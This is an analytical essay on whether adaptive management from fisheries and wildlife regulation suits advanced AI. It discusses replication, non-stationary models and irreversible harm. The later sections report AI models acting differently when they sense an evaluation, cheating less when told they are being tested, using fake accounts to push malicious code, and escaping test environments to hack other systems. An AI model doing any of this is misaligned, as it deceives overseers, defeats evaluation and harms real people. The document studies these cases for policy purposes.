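# Limits of the adaptive management analogy for regulating advanced AI

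## What adaptive management requires, and why it was proposed for AI

Adaptive management is a method for running a system that nobody fully understands. The manager treats each policy as an experiment, monitors the result and revises the policy accordingly. The ecologists C. S. Holling and Carl Walters developed it in the 1970s and 1980s for fisheries, rivers and wildlife, where decisions such as this year's catch limit can't wait until the science is settled. More recently, several scholars have proposed the method, or similar ones, for regulating advanced AI, meaning the large general-purpose models whose abilities change faster than legislatures can write rules about them. Whether the method transfers to AI depends on what it needs in order to work, which ecologists have had decades to learn, often from programs that failed.

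### The cycle

*Adaptive Management* (Williams and Brown, 2013) divides the method into a planning phase and a repeating phase. In the planning phase, managers and stakeholders agree on objectives, list possible actions, write down models that predict the effects of each action, and decide what to measure. In the repeating phase, managers choose an action, monitor the system, compare the results with each model's predictions, shift their confidence toward the models that predicted well, and choose again. Occasionally they interrupt this cycle to reconsider the objectives and the list of possible actions.

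The shift in confidence is an application of Bayes' theorem. Take two rival models, A and B, and let $p$ be the probability that the manager gives to A. After a season's data the new probability is

$$p' = \frac{L_A\,p}{L_A\,p + L_B\,(1-p)}$$

where $L_A$ is how probable those data were if A is right, and $L_B$ how probable they were if B is right. Start at even odds and suppose the data are three times as probable under A. Then $p$ rises to 0.75, and a second season like the first takes it to 0.9. But if A and B predicted the same thing, $L_A$ equals $L_B$ and $p$ does not move at all, however much data the monitoring brings in. So a manager who wants to learn has to care about which policies would make the models disagree.

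*Large-Scale Management Experiments and Learning by Doing* (Walters and Holling, 1990) distinguishes three kinds of learning. In trial and error, early choices are haphazard and later ones follow whatever worked better. In passive adaptive management, managers build a single best model from the data so far, act as if it were correct, and update it as more data arrive. In active adaptive management, they keep several models in play and choose a policy partly to learn which model is right, accepting some loss in short-term performance.

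Walters and Holling had two complaints about the passive form. First, it confounds the effects of management with those of the environment. After more than fifty years of monitoring some fisheries, people still debated bitterly whether fishing or the environment had caused their declines. Second, it can fail to reveal that a manager is using the wrong model, because the right model may predict the same results for as long as the manager acts as though the wrong one were true. Their example was a 1985 plan to restore a natural pattern of water flow to Everglades National Park, based on the single hypothesis that an unnatural pattern had caused the collapse in wading birds. But some of the birds may have moved their nesting to the Carolinas, or the collapse may have been caused by the loss of marshes at the edge of the system, mostly outside the area the plan affected. In either case, the birds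 would fail to recover and the monitoring would not show why.

For the active form, they recommended laying out the choice in a table. In this example, a fishery manager suspects that the fish stock is well below its most productive size, but can find out only by cutting the catch and letting the stock grow. The numbers are long-term values, with the status quo set at 1.

| Policy | If the current stock is already the best size | If a larger stock would be better |
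|---|---|---|
| Keep the status quo | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Experimentally increase the stock | 0.5 | 2.0 |

On a simple average, the experiment is the better choice unless the manager thinks the current stock is more than two-thirds likely to be right. A manager who looks only at the worst outcome will never try it, and Walters and Holling thought such caution hard to justify in someone acting for the public. The worst outcome here is only a poor return for a fishing industry, which matters for their argument. Their calculations also suggested that the best choice in any year was either to ignore the uncertainty or to make a fairly dramatic change, large enough to show how the system responds. Small experiments lowered the yield without speeding up the learning much.

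Still, Gregory, Ohlson and Arvai (2006), in *Deconstructing Adaptive Management*, thought the passive form sensible where managers are confident of the basic model and only need to refine its numbers, or where the law leaves little room to vary the policy. They added that in practice it often turns into trial and error, with vague hypotheses and patchy monitoring. The active form costs more and can put sensitive species at greater risk.

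### Duck seasons

Duck hunting regulation in the United States is the standard example of adaptive management working. Each year since 1995, the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service has chosen among a few preset packages of season length and bag limit, labeled restrictive, moderate and liberal, with a closed season also possible. The original models reflected two uncertainties about mallards. One was whether hunting deaths are additive, meaning they add to deaths from other causes, or compensatory, meaning fewer birds die of other causes when hunters take some. The other was how strongly reproduction depends on population density, and therefore how fast a reduced population recovers. Combining two answers to each question produced four competing models.

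The yearly procedure set out in the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Adaptive Harvest Management* (2024) follows the textbook closely. The agency computes in advance which package is best for every combination of duck numbers, habitat conditions and model weights (the probability given to each model). It picks the package for the current combination and records what each model predicts for the next breeding population. When the survey results come in, it raises the weights of the models whose predictions were close and lowers the others. It then uses the new weights to choose the next year's package.

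The learning was slow. In 2007, after a dozen years, the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service had made real progress on one question about mid-continent mallards, putting 90% of the weight on weakly density-dependent reproduction. But it put only 60% on additive mortality, the question hunters and biologists had argued about the longest, and called the evidence equivocal. The method also needs surveys every year. The pandemic stopped the main breeding survey in 2020 and 2021, and the agency's report for the 2022 season still used mallard weights from 2019.

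The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service no longer reweights competing models each year for mid-continent mallards, though accounts of the program often say it has done so since 1995. By the time of its *Adaptive Harvest Management* (2023), which covers the 2024 season, the agency had replaced those models with one integrated population model. The two old questions are now quantities in that model, which the agency re-estimates each year with a range of uncertainty. The agency still uses model weights for black ducks, scaup and eastern mallards. For the 2025 season, the inputs were 6.61 million mid-continent mallards and 5.16 million ponds (ponds matter because ducks breed on them), and the result was a liberal season.

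The choice of model can greatly affect hunting limits, as it did for northern pintails. For 2024, with 2.22 million pintails counted, the weighted models prescribed a limit of one bird a day. For 2025, the count fell to 1.97 million, but the limit rose to three because the agency had adopted a new model after several years of work on it.

The mallard case is imperfect. The program chose liberal seasons for 2023, 2024 and 2025, and Ducks Unlimited's *Waterfowl Season Outlook* reports that the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service is likely to recommend them again for 2027–28. Repeating the same policy gives few chances to test rival ideas about hunting against each other. The rulemaking process has also been burdensome. Until 2026 the Service had to publish at least four rulemaking documents a year, and over eight seasons the last of them appeared, on average, seven days before hunting began. The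 Service's *Process for Authorizing Seasonal Migratory Game Bird Hunting* (2026) replaces these documents with a memorandum every three years, or sooner if the decision frameworks prescribe a change. This exception is a trigger, a condition fixed in advance that changes the rule when it is met. The surveys and harvest decisions remain annual.

### The record, and a checklist

Adaptive management has worked for ducks, but it has seldom succeeded elsewhere. Walters (1997), in *Challenges in adaptive management of riparian and coastal ecosystems*, counted the 25 planning exercises he had taken part in over twenty years. Seven led to relatively large experiments, and he considered only two of those well planned, with adequate controls and replication. In two other cases the planners could not find a practical experiment. The rest either produced nothing or kept refining models, apparently because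 managers hoped modelling would make an experiment unnecessary. Walters also blamed cost, fear of ecological risk, self-interest inside agencies, and conflicts of value among environmentalists. This is one practitioner's tally of river and coastal projects, so the proportions may not hold in other fields. But Williams and Brown, who favour the method, still found relatively few success stories in 2013.

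Part of the trouble is that the name is cheap. Johnson and Pine, in *Governing for Learning*, describe the typical restoration program that calls itself adaptive. Nobody has written down alternative hypotheses, the monitoring lacks money, and no rule fixes what will change if the results disappoint. Years later the program has "data but no learning". Both they and Gregory and colleagues conclude that managers should screen a problem before applying the method to it, and both supply questions for the purpose. The two sets overlap a good deal and boil down to six conditions:

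1. The decision recurs, over time or across places, so that someone can use what the last round taught.
2. The uncertainty is reducible. Experts can write down plausible rival models, and evidence could tell them apart.
3. The manager has real control over the system, including the legal authority to act.
4. Monitoring is informative. It can compare outcomes with predictions, and the answer arrives in time to affect decisions.
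5. The risk of failure is tolerable, with thresholds and stopping rules to contain an experiment that goes wrong.
6. The manager is free to change course when the results come in.

Johnson and Pine say that a manager who answers "no" to even one of their screening questions should consider another framework. They also ask whether the parties can agree on measurable objectives and can list a finite set of options, because the cycle cannot start without both. The fifth condition comes only from Gregory and colleagues. Johnson and Pine's screening questions do not cover how bad the worst result might be, which is understandable in a literature about bag limits and river flows.

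Under the second condition, Johnson and Pine rule out environmental variation, such as next year's rainfall, because no experiment will reduce it. They also rule out "deep" uncertainty, where people do not know what they do not know and so cannot write the rival models.

### The proposals for AI

The case for applying adaptive management to AI starts from the pacing problem, the tendency of technology to change faster than the law that governs it. *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance* (Reuel and Undheim, 2024) made an early version of this case, with the European Union's AI Act as its main example. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed. General-purpose models did not fit its original risk tiers, and legislators had to add provisions for them before it passed. Reuel and Undheim argued that the Act might have been largely ineffective against these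 models if they had taken off after it passed. They also pointed out that nobody yet knows which governance measures work for AI. This is perhaps the better argument for an experimental approach, since the speed of change alone would only show that the rules need frequent updating.

Their remedy comes from adaptive *governance*, a broader idea in environmental policy that stresses flexibility and the involvement of many parties. They want binding minimum standards that regulators improve as knowledge grows and, where uncertainty is very high, a willingness to try measures and quickly revise any that prove counterproductive. In Walters and Holling's terms, that last part is trial and error. It may well be good advice, but it requires no rival models or advance predictions, and Johnson and Pine explicitly say that adaptive management is not an adapt-as-you-go process.

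Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, draw directly on the ecological work, citing Holling's 1978 book on adaptive management. They argue that AI systems behave like other complex systems, in that abilities appear abruptly as models grow and a fault in one widely used model can spread through everything built on it. They therefore conclude that policymakers should draw on adaptive management and build institutions that keep responding to new information. Adaptation is only one part of their advice, which also includes early intervention and a readiness to act on incomplete evidence.

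Two parts of Kolt and colleagues' argument are hard to reconcile with the checklist. First, they describe AI governance as a case of deep uncertainty, in which neither technologists nor policymakers can reliably predict what systems will be able to do. Johnson and Pine treat deep uncertainty as a reason to use a method other than adaptive management. The two groups may not mean quite the same thing by "deep", and some questions about AI are surely narrower than others, such as whether a reporting duty turns up more incidents. Still, the uncertainty that makes adaptation attractive to Kolt and colleagues looks very like the kind that makes an ecological problem unsuitable for it. Second, they observe that existing AI rules, including the EU AI Act, do not specify what information would lead to a change, and they think this openness may on balance be an advantage. It leaves room for surprises,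 but it also means there is no decision rule, and Johnson and Pine hold that a program without one can collect data for years and learn nothing.

The newest proposal is also the most careful about scope. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026), by Arden Rowell of the University of Illinois College of Law and Jonathan Wiener of Duke University Law School, was written for a series from George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center. It makes adaptive regulation (periodic review, retrospective evaluation and sequential updating) the default for emerging technologies, with an exception for extreme tail risks, the improbable outcomes with enormous consequences. For those, regulators would first specify the tail and then use tools such as scenario planning to imagine it before it occurs. A default with this exception is easier to defend than a general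 recommendation, and in effect it concedes the fifth condition on the checklist. It also depends heavily on recognising in advance which risks belong in the exception. Rowell and Wiener add a difficulty that duck managers mostly don't face, which is that a technology's operators may respond to a rule by circumventing it.

Similar ideas appear under other names. The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (2026) calls for continuous "regulatory learning" throughout the life of a rule. These proposals mainly borrow the habit of revision from ecology. They put much less emphasis on the more demanding parts, which are writing down rival predictions and choosing a policy because its results will distinguish between them.

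### Whose experiment?

The word "experiment" also shifts its meaning between the two fields. In the duck program, the experimental treatment is the season package. Hunters do the shooting, and the number of birds they take under a given package varies with the weather and their effort, but the agency picks the package, records the predictions and counts the ducks afterwards. The program already regulates private conduct, so it has a fairly exact counterpart in AI. A regulator could vary a rule, such as how much testing a developer must complete before releasing a model, and watch what happens to accidents and misuse. Trying out measures, as Reuel and Undheim propose, is an experiment in this sense.

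On the other reading, the model's release is the experiment. A company releases a new system, people discover what it does, and regulators then write or change the rules. Kolt and colleagues have something like this in mind when they suggest that regulators might amend safety standards based on interim results from red-teaming, which is the deliberate attempt to make a model misbehave. In this case the regulator does not choose the treatment, its size or its timing, and nobody has to write down a prediction beforehand. The closest equivalent in ecology is what Williams and Brown call "wait-and-see management", in which managers don't intervene and rely on natural variation to learn enough. They list it as an alternative to adaptive management.

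The answers to the checklist differ between the two readings. A regulator that varies its own rule controls the treatment and can usually repeal the rule, while one that learns from model releases controls much less, and no one can recall a model once it has been available for anyone to download. In practice both kinds of experiment run at the same time. If a regulator tightens a testing rule in a year when companies release several new models, and the number of reported incidents then changes, either the rule or the models could be the cause. Walters and Holling complained of the same difficulty in separating causes in fisheries.

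## Learning without replicates, controls or a stable system

A manager needs a comparison to separate the effect of a rule from everything else that changed in the same year. Ecologists look for replicates, which are similar, separately managed units that can all receive the same policy, and for controls, which are units or periods without it. Having many of them makes the results more precise. It also changes which risks are worth taking, as Walters and Holling illustrated with a worked example.

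### Ten units

Imagine ten similar lakes under one policy, each yielding 1.0 a year. Someone proposes a new policy. If the pessimistic hypothesis is true, a lake under the new policy yields 0.5, and if the optimistic one is true it yields 1.2. The effects wear off within a year. Let $p$ be the probability that the pessimistic hypothesis is true. The expected yield of a treated lake is then

$$0.5p + 1.2(1-p) = 1.2 - 0.7p$$

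which equals the baseline of 1.0 when $p = 0.2/0.7 = 2/7$, or about 0.29. A manager who expects to learn nothing should treat all ten lakes below that figure and none above it.

Learning raises the threshold. At $p = 0.45$ a treated lake has an expected yield of only 0.885, so treating all ten lowers the total expected yield by 1.15 in the first year. But if the pessimists are right, the loss lasts only one year, because the manager then goes back to the old policy. If the optimists are right, the gain is 2.0 every year from then on. Walters and Holling calculated the best number of lakes to treat by working backward from the value of what the manager would know later. When the lakes vary independently, the best policy treats all ten up to a $p$ of about 0.45, and fewer and fewer above that.

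The trial is worthwhile because ten lakes give a clear answer. Walters and Holling gave each lake's yield a variance of 0.25, or a standard deviation of 0.5. The yields predicted by the two hypotheses differ by only 0.7, so the result from one lake could easily favor the wrong hypothesis. The average of ten independent lakes has a standard deviation of about 0.16, which makes a difference of 0.7 easy to detect.

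Lakes that share their good and bad years are much less informative. If $\rho$ is the correlation between any two lakes, the average of $n$ treated lakes has a standard deviation of

$$0.5\sqrt{\frac{1+(n-1)\rho}{n}}$$

With $\rho = 0.5$ and ten lakes this is 0.37, about what two independent lakes would give. The manager does better by treating five lakes and leaving five alone, because a bad year that hits both groups cancels out of the comparison. The difference between the groups then has a standard deviation of 0.22. Walters and Holling found that with correlated units the best policy is to treat fewer of them and abandon the experiment at a lower $p$. They thought that with a single, unique system the balance of learning and risk often does not favour an experiment.

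Advanced AI is closer to the single system than to the ten lakes. A few models serve most of the world, so a flaw in one of them is present in every country on the same day. For that kind of failure, the correlation between countries is close to 1. A model released everywhere also leaves no untreated group for comparison.

### Candidate replicates

Staged releases are the most obvious source of comparison. ProPakistani's *GPT 5.5 Reportedly Ahead of Anthropic’s Hyped Up Mythos in Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Anthropic restricted its Mythos Preview model to critical industry partners because of cybersecurity risks. The restriction may well have been prudent, but those partners don't represent the public. If companies that defend important systems use the model for a few months without incident, we learn little about what criminals would do with it.

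OpenAI's *path to astra* reports that the GPT-6 Astra model refuses a broader range of cyber requests from accounts that OpenAI assesses as higher risk. Comparing these accounts with the rest would be misleading because the stricter treatment goes to the people most likely to cause trouble. OpenAI could avoid this bias by randomly assigning the stricter setting among accounts near the risk threshold. Such a trial is probably the most practical source of real controls outside a laboratory, though it would still miss harms that never appear in the company's records.

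Another candidate is the regulatory sandbox, which lets a firm test a product under supervision without immediately facing all the usual regulatory consequences. By 2020, regulators in more than 50 jurisdictions had adopted some form of sandbox for financial technology, according to *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024). The EU AI Act requires every member state to establish one for AI. These 27 sandboxes are not replicates, because firms choose whether to apply and each brings a different product. According to the account in *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues, 2026), sandboxes are mainly useful for learning how to turn abstract legal requirements into tests that engineers can run. The European Commission could use that knowledge to revise the rules, but it would still lack an estimate of how many accidents a rule prevents.

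In Koh and Sanguanmoo's own model, a developer learns privately about a technology's harms as development proceeds, and at any given level of optimism wants to go further than the regulator would. If the harms are rare and extreme, each period without a disaster makes the developer slightly more optimistic, in the worst case just enough to continue past the point where the regulator would have stopped. The regulator's best protection is a hard limit on development, which it moves only when its own beliefs change. A company's willingness to continue after an uneventful year is therefore poor evidence that the regulator should relax the limit.

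Countries and US states are the closest thing AI regulation has to the separate lakes ecologists can compare, since their rules differ. But if one country requires more testing before release, the developer may test the model once and ship the same version everywhere, so countries without the requirement also get the tested model. The effects of rules about use, such as what an employer may do with a model, stay more local. EU countries share a rulebook but enforce it differently. Lewis, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act*, counted ten Irish agencies and departments with market surveillance duties under related product laws, plus nine bodies that protect fundamental rights, and found it unclear how authorities across the EU would coordinate. Nobody planned these differences as experimental treatments, and it would be hard even to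 specify what each country's treatment was. US states differ more in the rules themselves, though that could change if one of the attempts to override their laws succeeds.

### Four working days in Italy

Occasionally a government creates a comparison by accident. On 1 April 2023 the Italian data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and it lifted the ban late that month. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, used the ban to estimate what ChatGPT was doing for programmers. They collected daily activity for more than 36,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, in Italy and in three comparison countries, Austria, France and Spain. Their method, called difference-in-differences, takes the change in Italy and subtracts the change elsewhere:

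$$\text{effect} = (\text{Italy after} - \text{Italy before}) - (\text{others after} - \text{others before})$$

The "before" period was Monday to Thursday in the last week of March, and the "after" period was Monday to Thursday of the following week, which ended early for Easter.

Overall, the ban had no significant effect on output. On an average day about 23% of users did some productive work on the site, and the ban changed this by 0.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.8. More surprisingly, less experienced users (those with accounts created in 2017 or later) became about 2 percentage points more likely to produce something on a given day, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. Experienced users closed somewhat fewer issues (reported bugs and open tasks). Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that faulty answers from ChatGPT had been slowing novices down, though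 they could not rule out that ChatGPT was simply a distraction.

Placebo tests that moved the start of the ban to a week earlier, or to the week before Easter 2022, produced no comparable pattern. Even so, the ban was a weak treatment. Searches for virtual private networks, which hide a user's location, jumped in Italy within days, and rival tools such as Claude, Bard and GitHub Copilot stayed available. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) adds that some of the developers may never have used ChatGPT. The effect on novices peaked two days after the ban and then shrank.

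The ban was a relatively good natural experiment, with a sudden start, similar neighbours and daily data. But the study looked at a week of coding, which was not the reason for the ban. A study like this has almost no chance of detecting rare and severe harms. If AI contributed to one disaster a year worldwide, and Italy's share matched its share of the world's population, about 0.7%, the chance of a disaster in Italy during a four-week ban would be roughly one in 1,800. The record would almost certainly look the same whether the ban prevented every such disaster or none. Harm also crosses borders, so Italy's ban does little to protect an Italian hospital from an attacker who lives elsewhere.

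Gregory and colleagues found this problem in forestry. Managers can thin one stretch of forest, burn another and leave a third alone, which is a sound experimental design. But the treatments are meant to limit wildfire damage, so testing them depends on a fire that may come halfway through the program, fifty years later or never. They concluded that an experimental approach may be unreasonable when the answer depends on rare, randomly triggered events. They mention running the trial for longer as one remedy, but this helps only if the system stays much the same in the meantime.

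### One system as its own control

Walters argued that managers could experiment on the Everglades, though others said this was impossible because there was only one of it. The effect of a policy is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Nobody observes the second, so every control is a kind of model for predicting it, and a nearby lake is not obviously a better predictor than the same lake last year. A manager with a unique system can compare before with after, or switch the policy on and off. Walters proposed this for the Columbia River, where dam operators were giving up more than $40 million a year in power production to release extra spring water for young salmon, with very uncertain results. They could have varied the flow from year to year in a planned sequence, or paired one year of high flow with one of normal flow in two-year blocks.

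*Beyond Code* (2025) comes close to this design for AI. It uses the same Italian ban but tracks developers weekly before, during and after it, with France or Portugal for comparison. An effect that appears when the policy starts and disappears when it stops is harder to attribute to coincidence.

Walters and Holling were more pessimistic in 1990. They described a long and sad experience, especially in fisheries, with applying one policy after another to a whole system and hoping to learn from the sequence. One problem is what they called time-treatment interaction, in which a policy's effect depends on when it starts. For example, a policy that makes a population more sensitive to warm water may look harmless in cool years and disastrous in warm ones. Adding more treated and untreated units doesn't help if all the treatments start at the same time.

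A "staircase" design, which starts the treatment in different units at different times, helps distinguish the treatment's effects from changes in the environment. Suppose hatcheries open in years 1, 5 and 9, and survival at the first one collapses in year 6. If something about running a hatchery causes a collapse after five years, the others should collapse in years 10 and 14. If the ocean changed in year 6, the second hatchery should decline with the first, and the third should do badly from the start. This design needs more units than most field studies can include.

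Canada's Salmonid Enhancement Program began in 1974 with $300 million and a plan to spend ten years on pilot studies before expanding whatever worked. Most of the early money went into large hatcheries, which performed well at first. Then far fewer of their fish survived at sea. The program's biologists blamed warm water in the North Pacific. Critics pointed out that wild salmon in the same ocean had shown no consistent decline. The defenders replied that hatchery fish might be more sensitive to warm water, perhaps because they carried more disease. Walters and Holling noted that research on any particular disease could not refute this, because the defenders could always propose another mechanism. Only hatcheries opened later could settle the matter, and that would take about 25 years. The few later ones already open seemed to be following the same decline. In 1997 Walters still described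 the dispute as open, and he estimated that an experimental cut in hatchery releases would cost $10 million to $100 million a year in lost catches.

A developer or a regulator could defend a failed AI rule in the same way, by saying that it would have worked on last year's models, and they might be right. A staircase design, in which states adopt the same rule in successive years, would not test that claim cleanly, because each state would be applying the rule to different models.

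### A moving target

Results from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, illustrate how fast those models change. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers tests of three OpenAI models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network that AISI built with no deliberate way in. According to Faisal's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* (2026), experts spent five months on the network and expected it to hold for some time. The older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every attempt. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, after an infrastructure fault stopped its twelfth.

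AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave extra access at the start, so the result is weak evidence of what an ordinary customer could do. It does show that data on one model can be a poor guide to the next. A regulator who had watched GPT-5.6 Sol fail a hundred times would have had excellent evidence about that model but would have badly misjudged its successor.

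The size of the jump depends partly on the test. Breaking into a network takes a chain of steps, so a moderate improvement at each step can turn constant failure into constant success. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular, reports a smaller jump on a set of 226 separate challenges. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of them, which is still about two and a half times as many as the 34 that GPT-5.6 Sol solved.

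The treatment can also change while the model's name stays the same. According to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview completed an older AISI test network in 3 of 10 attempts, and a later version did so in 6 of 10. If the two versions were equally capable, a gap at least that large in the later version's favour would still occur by chance nearly one time in five. But the later version also completed a second network, a simulated industrial control system, which no earlier model had done.

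Ecologists would call this a non-stationary system, one whose underlying behaviour changes over time. Duck managers could pool a dozen years of surveys because mallards changed little over that period. A regulator of AI has to discount old evidence. If it halves the weight of its data with each new generation of models, it will never hold more than the equivalent of two generations' data, however long it keeps monitoring ($1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac14 + \dots = 2$). Gregory and colleagues advise managers working in changing conditions to keep an experiment tightly bounded in space and time. For AI, this advice conflicts with the wildfire problem, since a short trial can detect only harms that happen often.

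### Subjects that react to measurement

Unlike ducks being counted, AI models may behave better when they are being evaluated. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports a test in which a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be under evaluation in 96% of cases.

A model can recognise that it may be being tested without acting any differently, so this awareness alone does not invalidate the tests. Anthropic's audits looked for cases in which the awareness affected a choice, and found signs of this in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, against 32% to 36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company offered little or no estimate of how far behaviour changed, or in which direction.

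One small experiment estimated how much a model's behaviour changes when it is told it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task designed to tempt them to cheat, with and without a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With the line added, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for the previous model, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The work took a few days and used one deliberately chosen task, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the effect is general, though, a regulator comparing the two models under obvious test conditions would see 53% against 7% and greatly overrate the improvement.

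A similar dispute followed an incident in July 2026, when Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts during an AISI test to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better in follow-up work, but two possible causes had changed together, as they did in the hatcheries. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of being tested explains the improvement.

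Ecologists have a milder version of the problem, because much of their data comes from people with something at stake. Fishers adjust to each new rule and go where the fish are, so catch per trip can stay high while the stock shrinks. Walters warned that estimates based on such catches tend to overstate abundance, and that local people paid to gather data might report it falsely. Managers can respond by counting the fish another way. But an AI system may itself react to being measured, and a second test may set off the same reaction.

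### Inside the laboratory and outside it

However, researchers can copy software, run it again and read its records, which they cannot do with a lake or a salmon population. After the July incident, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*) put the same model through simulated replications of the original evaluation. It frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

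AI developers can examine very large numbers of cases. OpenAI used more than 54,000 internal coding tasks in a simulation of GPT-6 Astra's behaviour. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company searched about 481 million transcripts for similar cases after several of its models broke into real systems during tests. The search found the four incidents the company already knew about and nothing else similar or worse. But such searches can miss incidents, as an earlier scan of about 141,000 transcripts had missed one of the four.

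AI has better replication inside the laboratory than any ecosystem. But 54,000 runs of one model are replicates of that model only. Ecologists use the term pseudoreplication for treating many samples from one lake as if they came from many lakes, and a regulator would make the same mistake by treating many runs of GPT-6 Astra as evidence about AI models in general. The runs also leave out most of what a rule is meant to change, including how attackers adapt, how quickly other companies repair their systems and how millions of users use a model in ways its developer never thought to test.

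Walters had a similar argument with Canadian fisheries biologists about sockeye salmon on the Fraser River. He and a colleague wanted to reduce fishing across the whole river to see whether the stocks would rebuild. The biologists proposed a cheaper pilot at one or a few spawning sites. Walters objected that a pilot could not show the most important effect, which was whether a larger population would spread into abandoned spawning grounds. Pink salmon had already done so on the same river, growing from a few thousand fish in one upstream tributary in the early 1950s to several million by the late 1980s.

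## Irreversible harm and the conflict with precaution

Walters thought the hardest case was not a unique system but a treatment that nobody can effectively reverse, and he reserved the phrase "really nasty situations" for such treatments. Managers of a single river can at least switch a policy on and off, unless the treatment is permanent. In that case, any unit they treat wrongly is lost for good, so they have to predict the effect with a model. Walters had little faith in these predictions because several models often fitted the historical data equally well but disagreed sharply about what a new policy would do.

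Walters advised looking for a reversible treatment that resembles the permanent one. On the Hudson River, nuclear power plants were drawing in fish larvae with their cooling water, and environmental groups wanted cooling towers that could cost up to $1 billion. Walters preferred to have the plants shut down for refuelling on a shared two-year cycle, so that biologists could compare years of high and low intake. This would cost several million dollars a year, but the operators could stop at any time.

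In environmental law, the Center for Progressive Reform's *Making Good Use of Adaptive Management* calls adaptive management inappropriate where a problem involves only one decision, produces an irreversible outcome or doesn't allow the decision to be changed later. In these cases there is no later decision for the method to improve.

### What a trial is worth

A small calculation shows how much depends on being able to go back. It comes from no published source, though it borrows its payoffs from Walters and Holling's ten lakes. One system yields 1.0 a year under the old policy, and the manager cares about the next ten years. A new policy yields 1.2 a year if it works and 0.5 if it fails, and a single year's trial reveals which. Success is therefore worth an extra 2.0 over the decade. If $p$ is the chance of failure and $L$ is the total loss from failure, the trial pays when $2(1-p) > pL$,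 or

$$p < \frac{2}{2+L}$$

| If the policy fails | Total loss $L$ | The trial pays if the chance of failure is below |
|---|---|---|
| The manager goes back after one year | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| The yield stays at 0.5 for all ten years | 5 | 2/7, or about 0.29 |
| The yield is zero for all ten years | 10 | 1/6, or about 0.17 |
| The loss equals 1,000 years of baseline yield | 1,000 | about 1 in 500 |

The limit is also 2/7 for a manager who expects to learn nothing. When the loss is permanent, the manager still learns the truth from the trial after a year but can't act on it. Beyond that point, the limit depends only on the size of the loss. A 1% chance of failure is five times the limit in the last row.

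### Which AI outcomes can be undone

A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers. Withdrawal doesn't undo harm that users have already done, but it stops further exposure. If the developer publishes the model's weights, the learned numbers needed to run it, other people can copy them and run the model on suitable hardware. Repealing the rule that allowed publication would not remove those copies.

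Dependence is harder to classify as reversible or irreversible. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, suggest that schools may be unable to give up language models even after the harm to learning becomes clear. "Unable" may be too strong, but undoing such a habit would probably take years, and pupils in school during that time could not repeat those years of schooling.

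The most extreme harms are mass death and a permanent loss of human control over AI systems. After either, there might be nobody left to apply what was learned, or nobody with the power to do so. After a badly chosen duck hunting season, the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service can still set the next one.

Testing a model before release reduces exposure but doesn't always prevent it. Reuters reported in December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed cases of AI agents escaping test environments and hacking other systems.

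### Weak and strong precaution

The precautionary principle is a family of rules that allow or require protective action against serious harm before anyone has proved the harm. Under the weak form, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. *Precautions & nature* quotes this wording from the 1992 Rio Declaration. The Science and Environmental Health Network's *The Precautionary Principle* (1998) gives the example of smokers who quit because the evidence on lung cancer was growing, before scientists had settled the question.

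Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, describe a "hard" version of the precautionary principle that prohibits any possibly dangerous action until its proponent proves it safe. They think it would rule out developing transformative AI for the foreseeable future, and they reject it because regulation can do more harm than the risk it addresses. They are more sympathetic to the European Union's version, which weighs the drawbacks of regulating against those of not regulating.

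Weak precaution and adaptive management fit together well enough. A regulator can impose a provisional limit on incomplete evidence, watch what happens and revise it. The strong form produces a real conflict, which rests on three premises:

1. Learning needs exposure.
2. Strong precaution forbids exposure until someone has shown that it is safe.
3. Some of the evidence of safety comes only from exposure.

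If all three hold, a precautionary ban can never end, because it blocks the evidence needed to lift it. But how far they hold depends a good deal on the kind of harm.

### How much learning needs exposure

Two economic models of AI adoption give opposite answers, mainly because they make different assumptions about how people learn.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, each sector of the economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. With probability $\mu$ the new technology will cause a disaster, which then arrives at random at an average rate $\lambda$. Some sectors that have already switched will be unable to switch back. Every quiet year makes a disaster seem less likely, and the odds fall as

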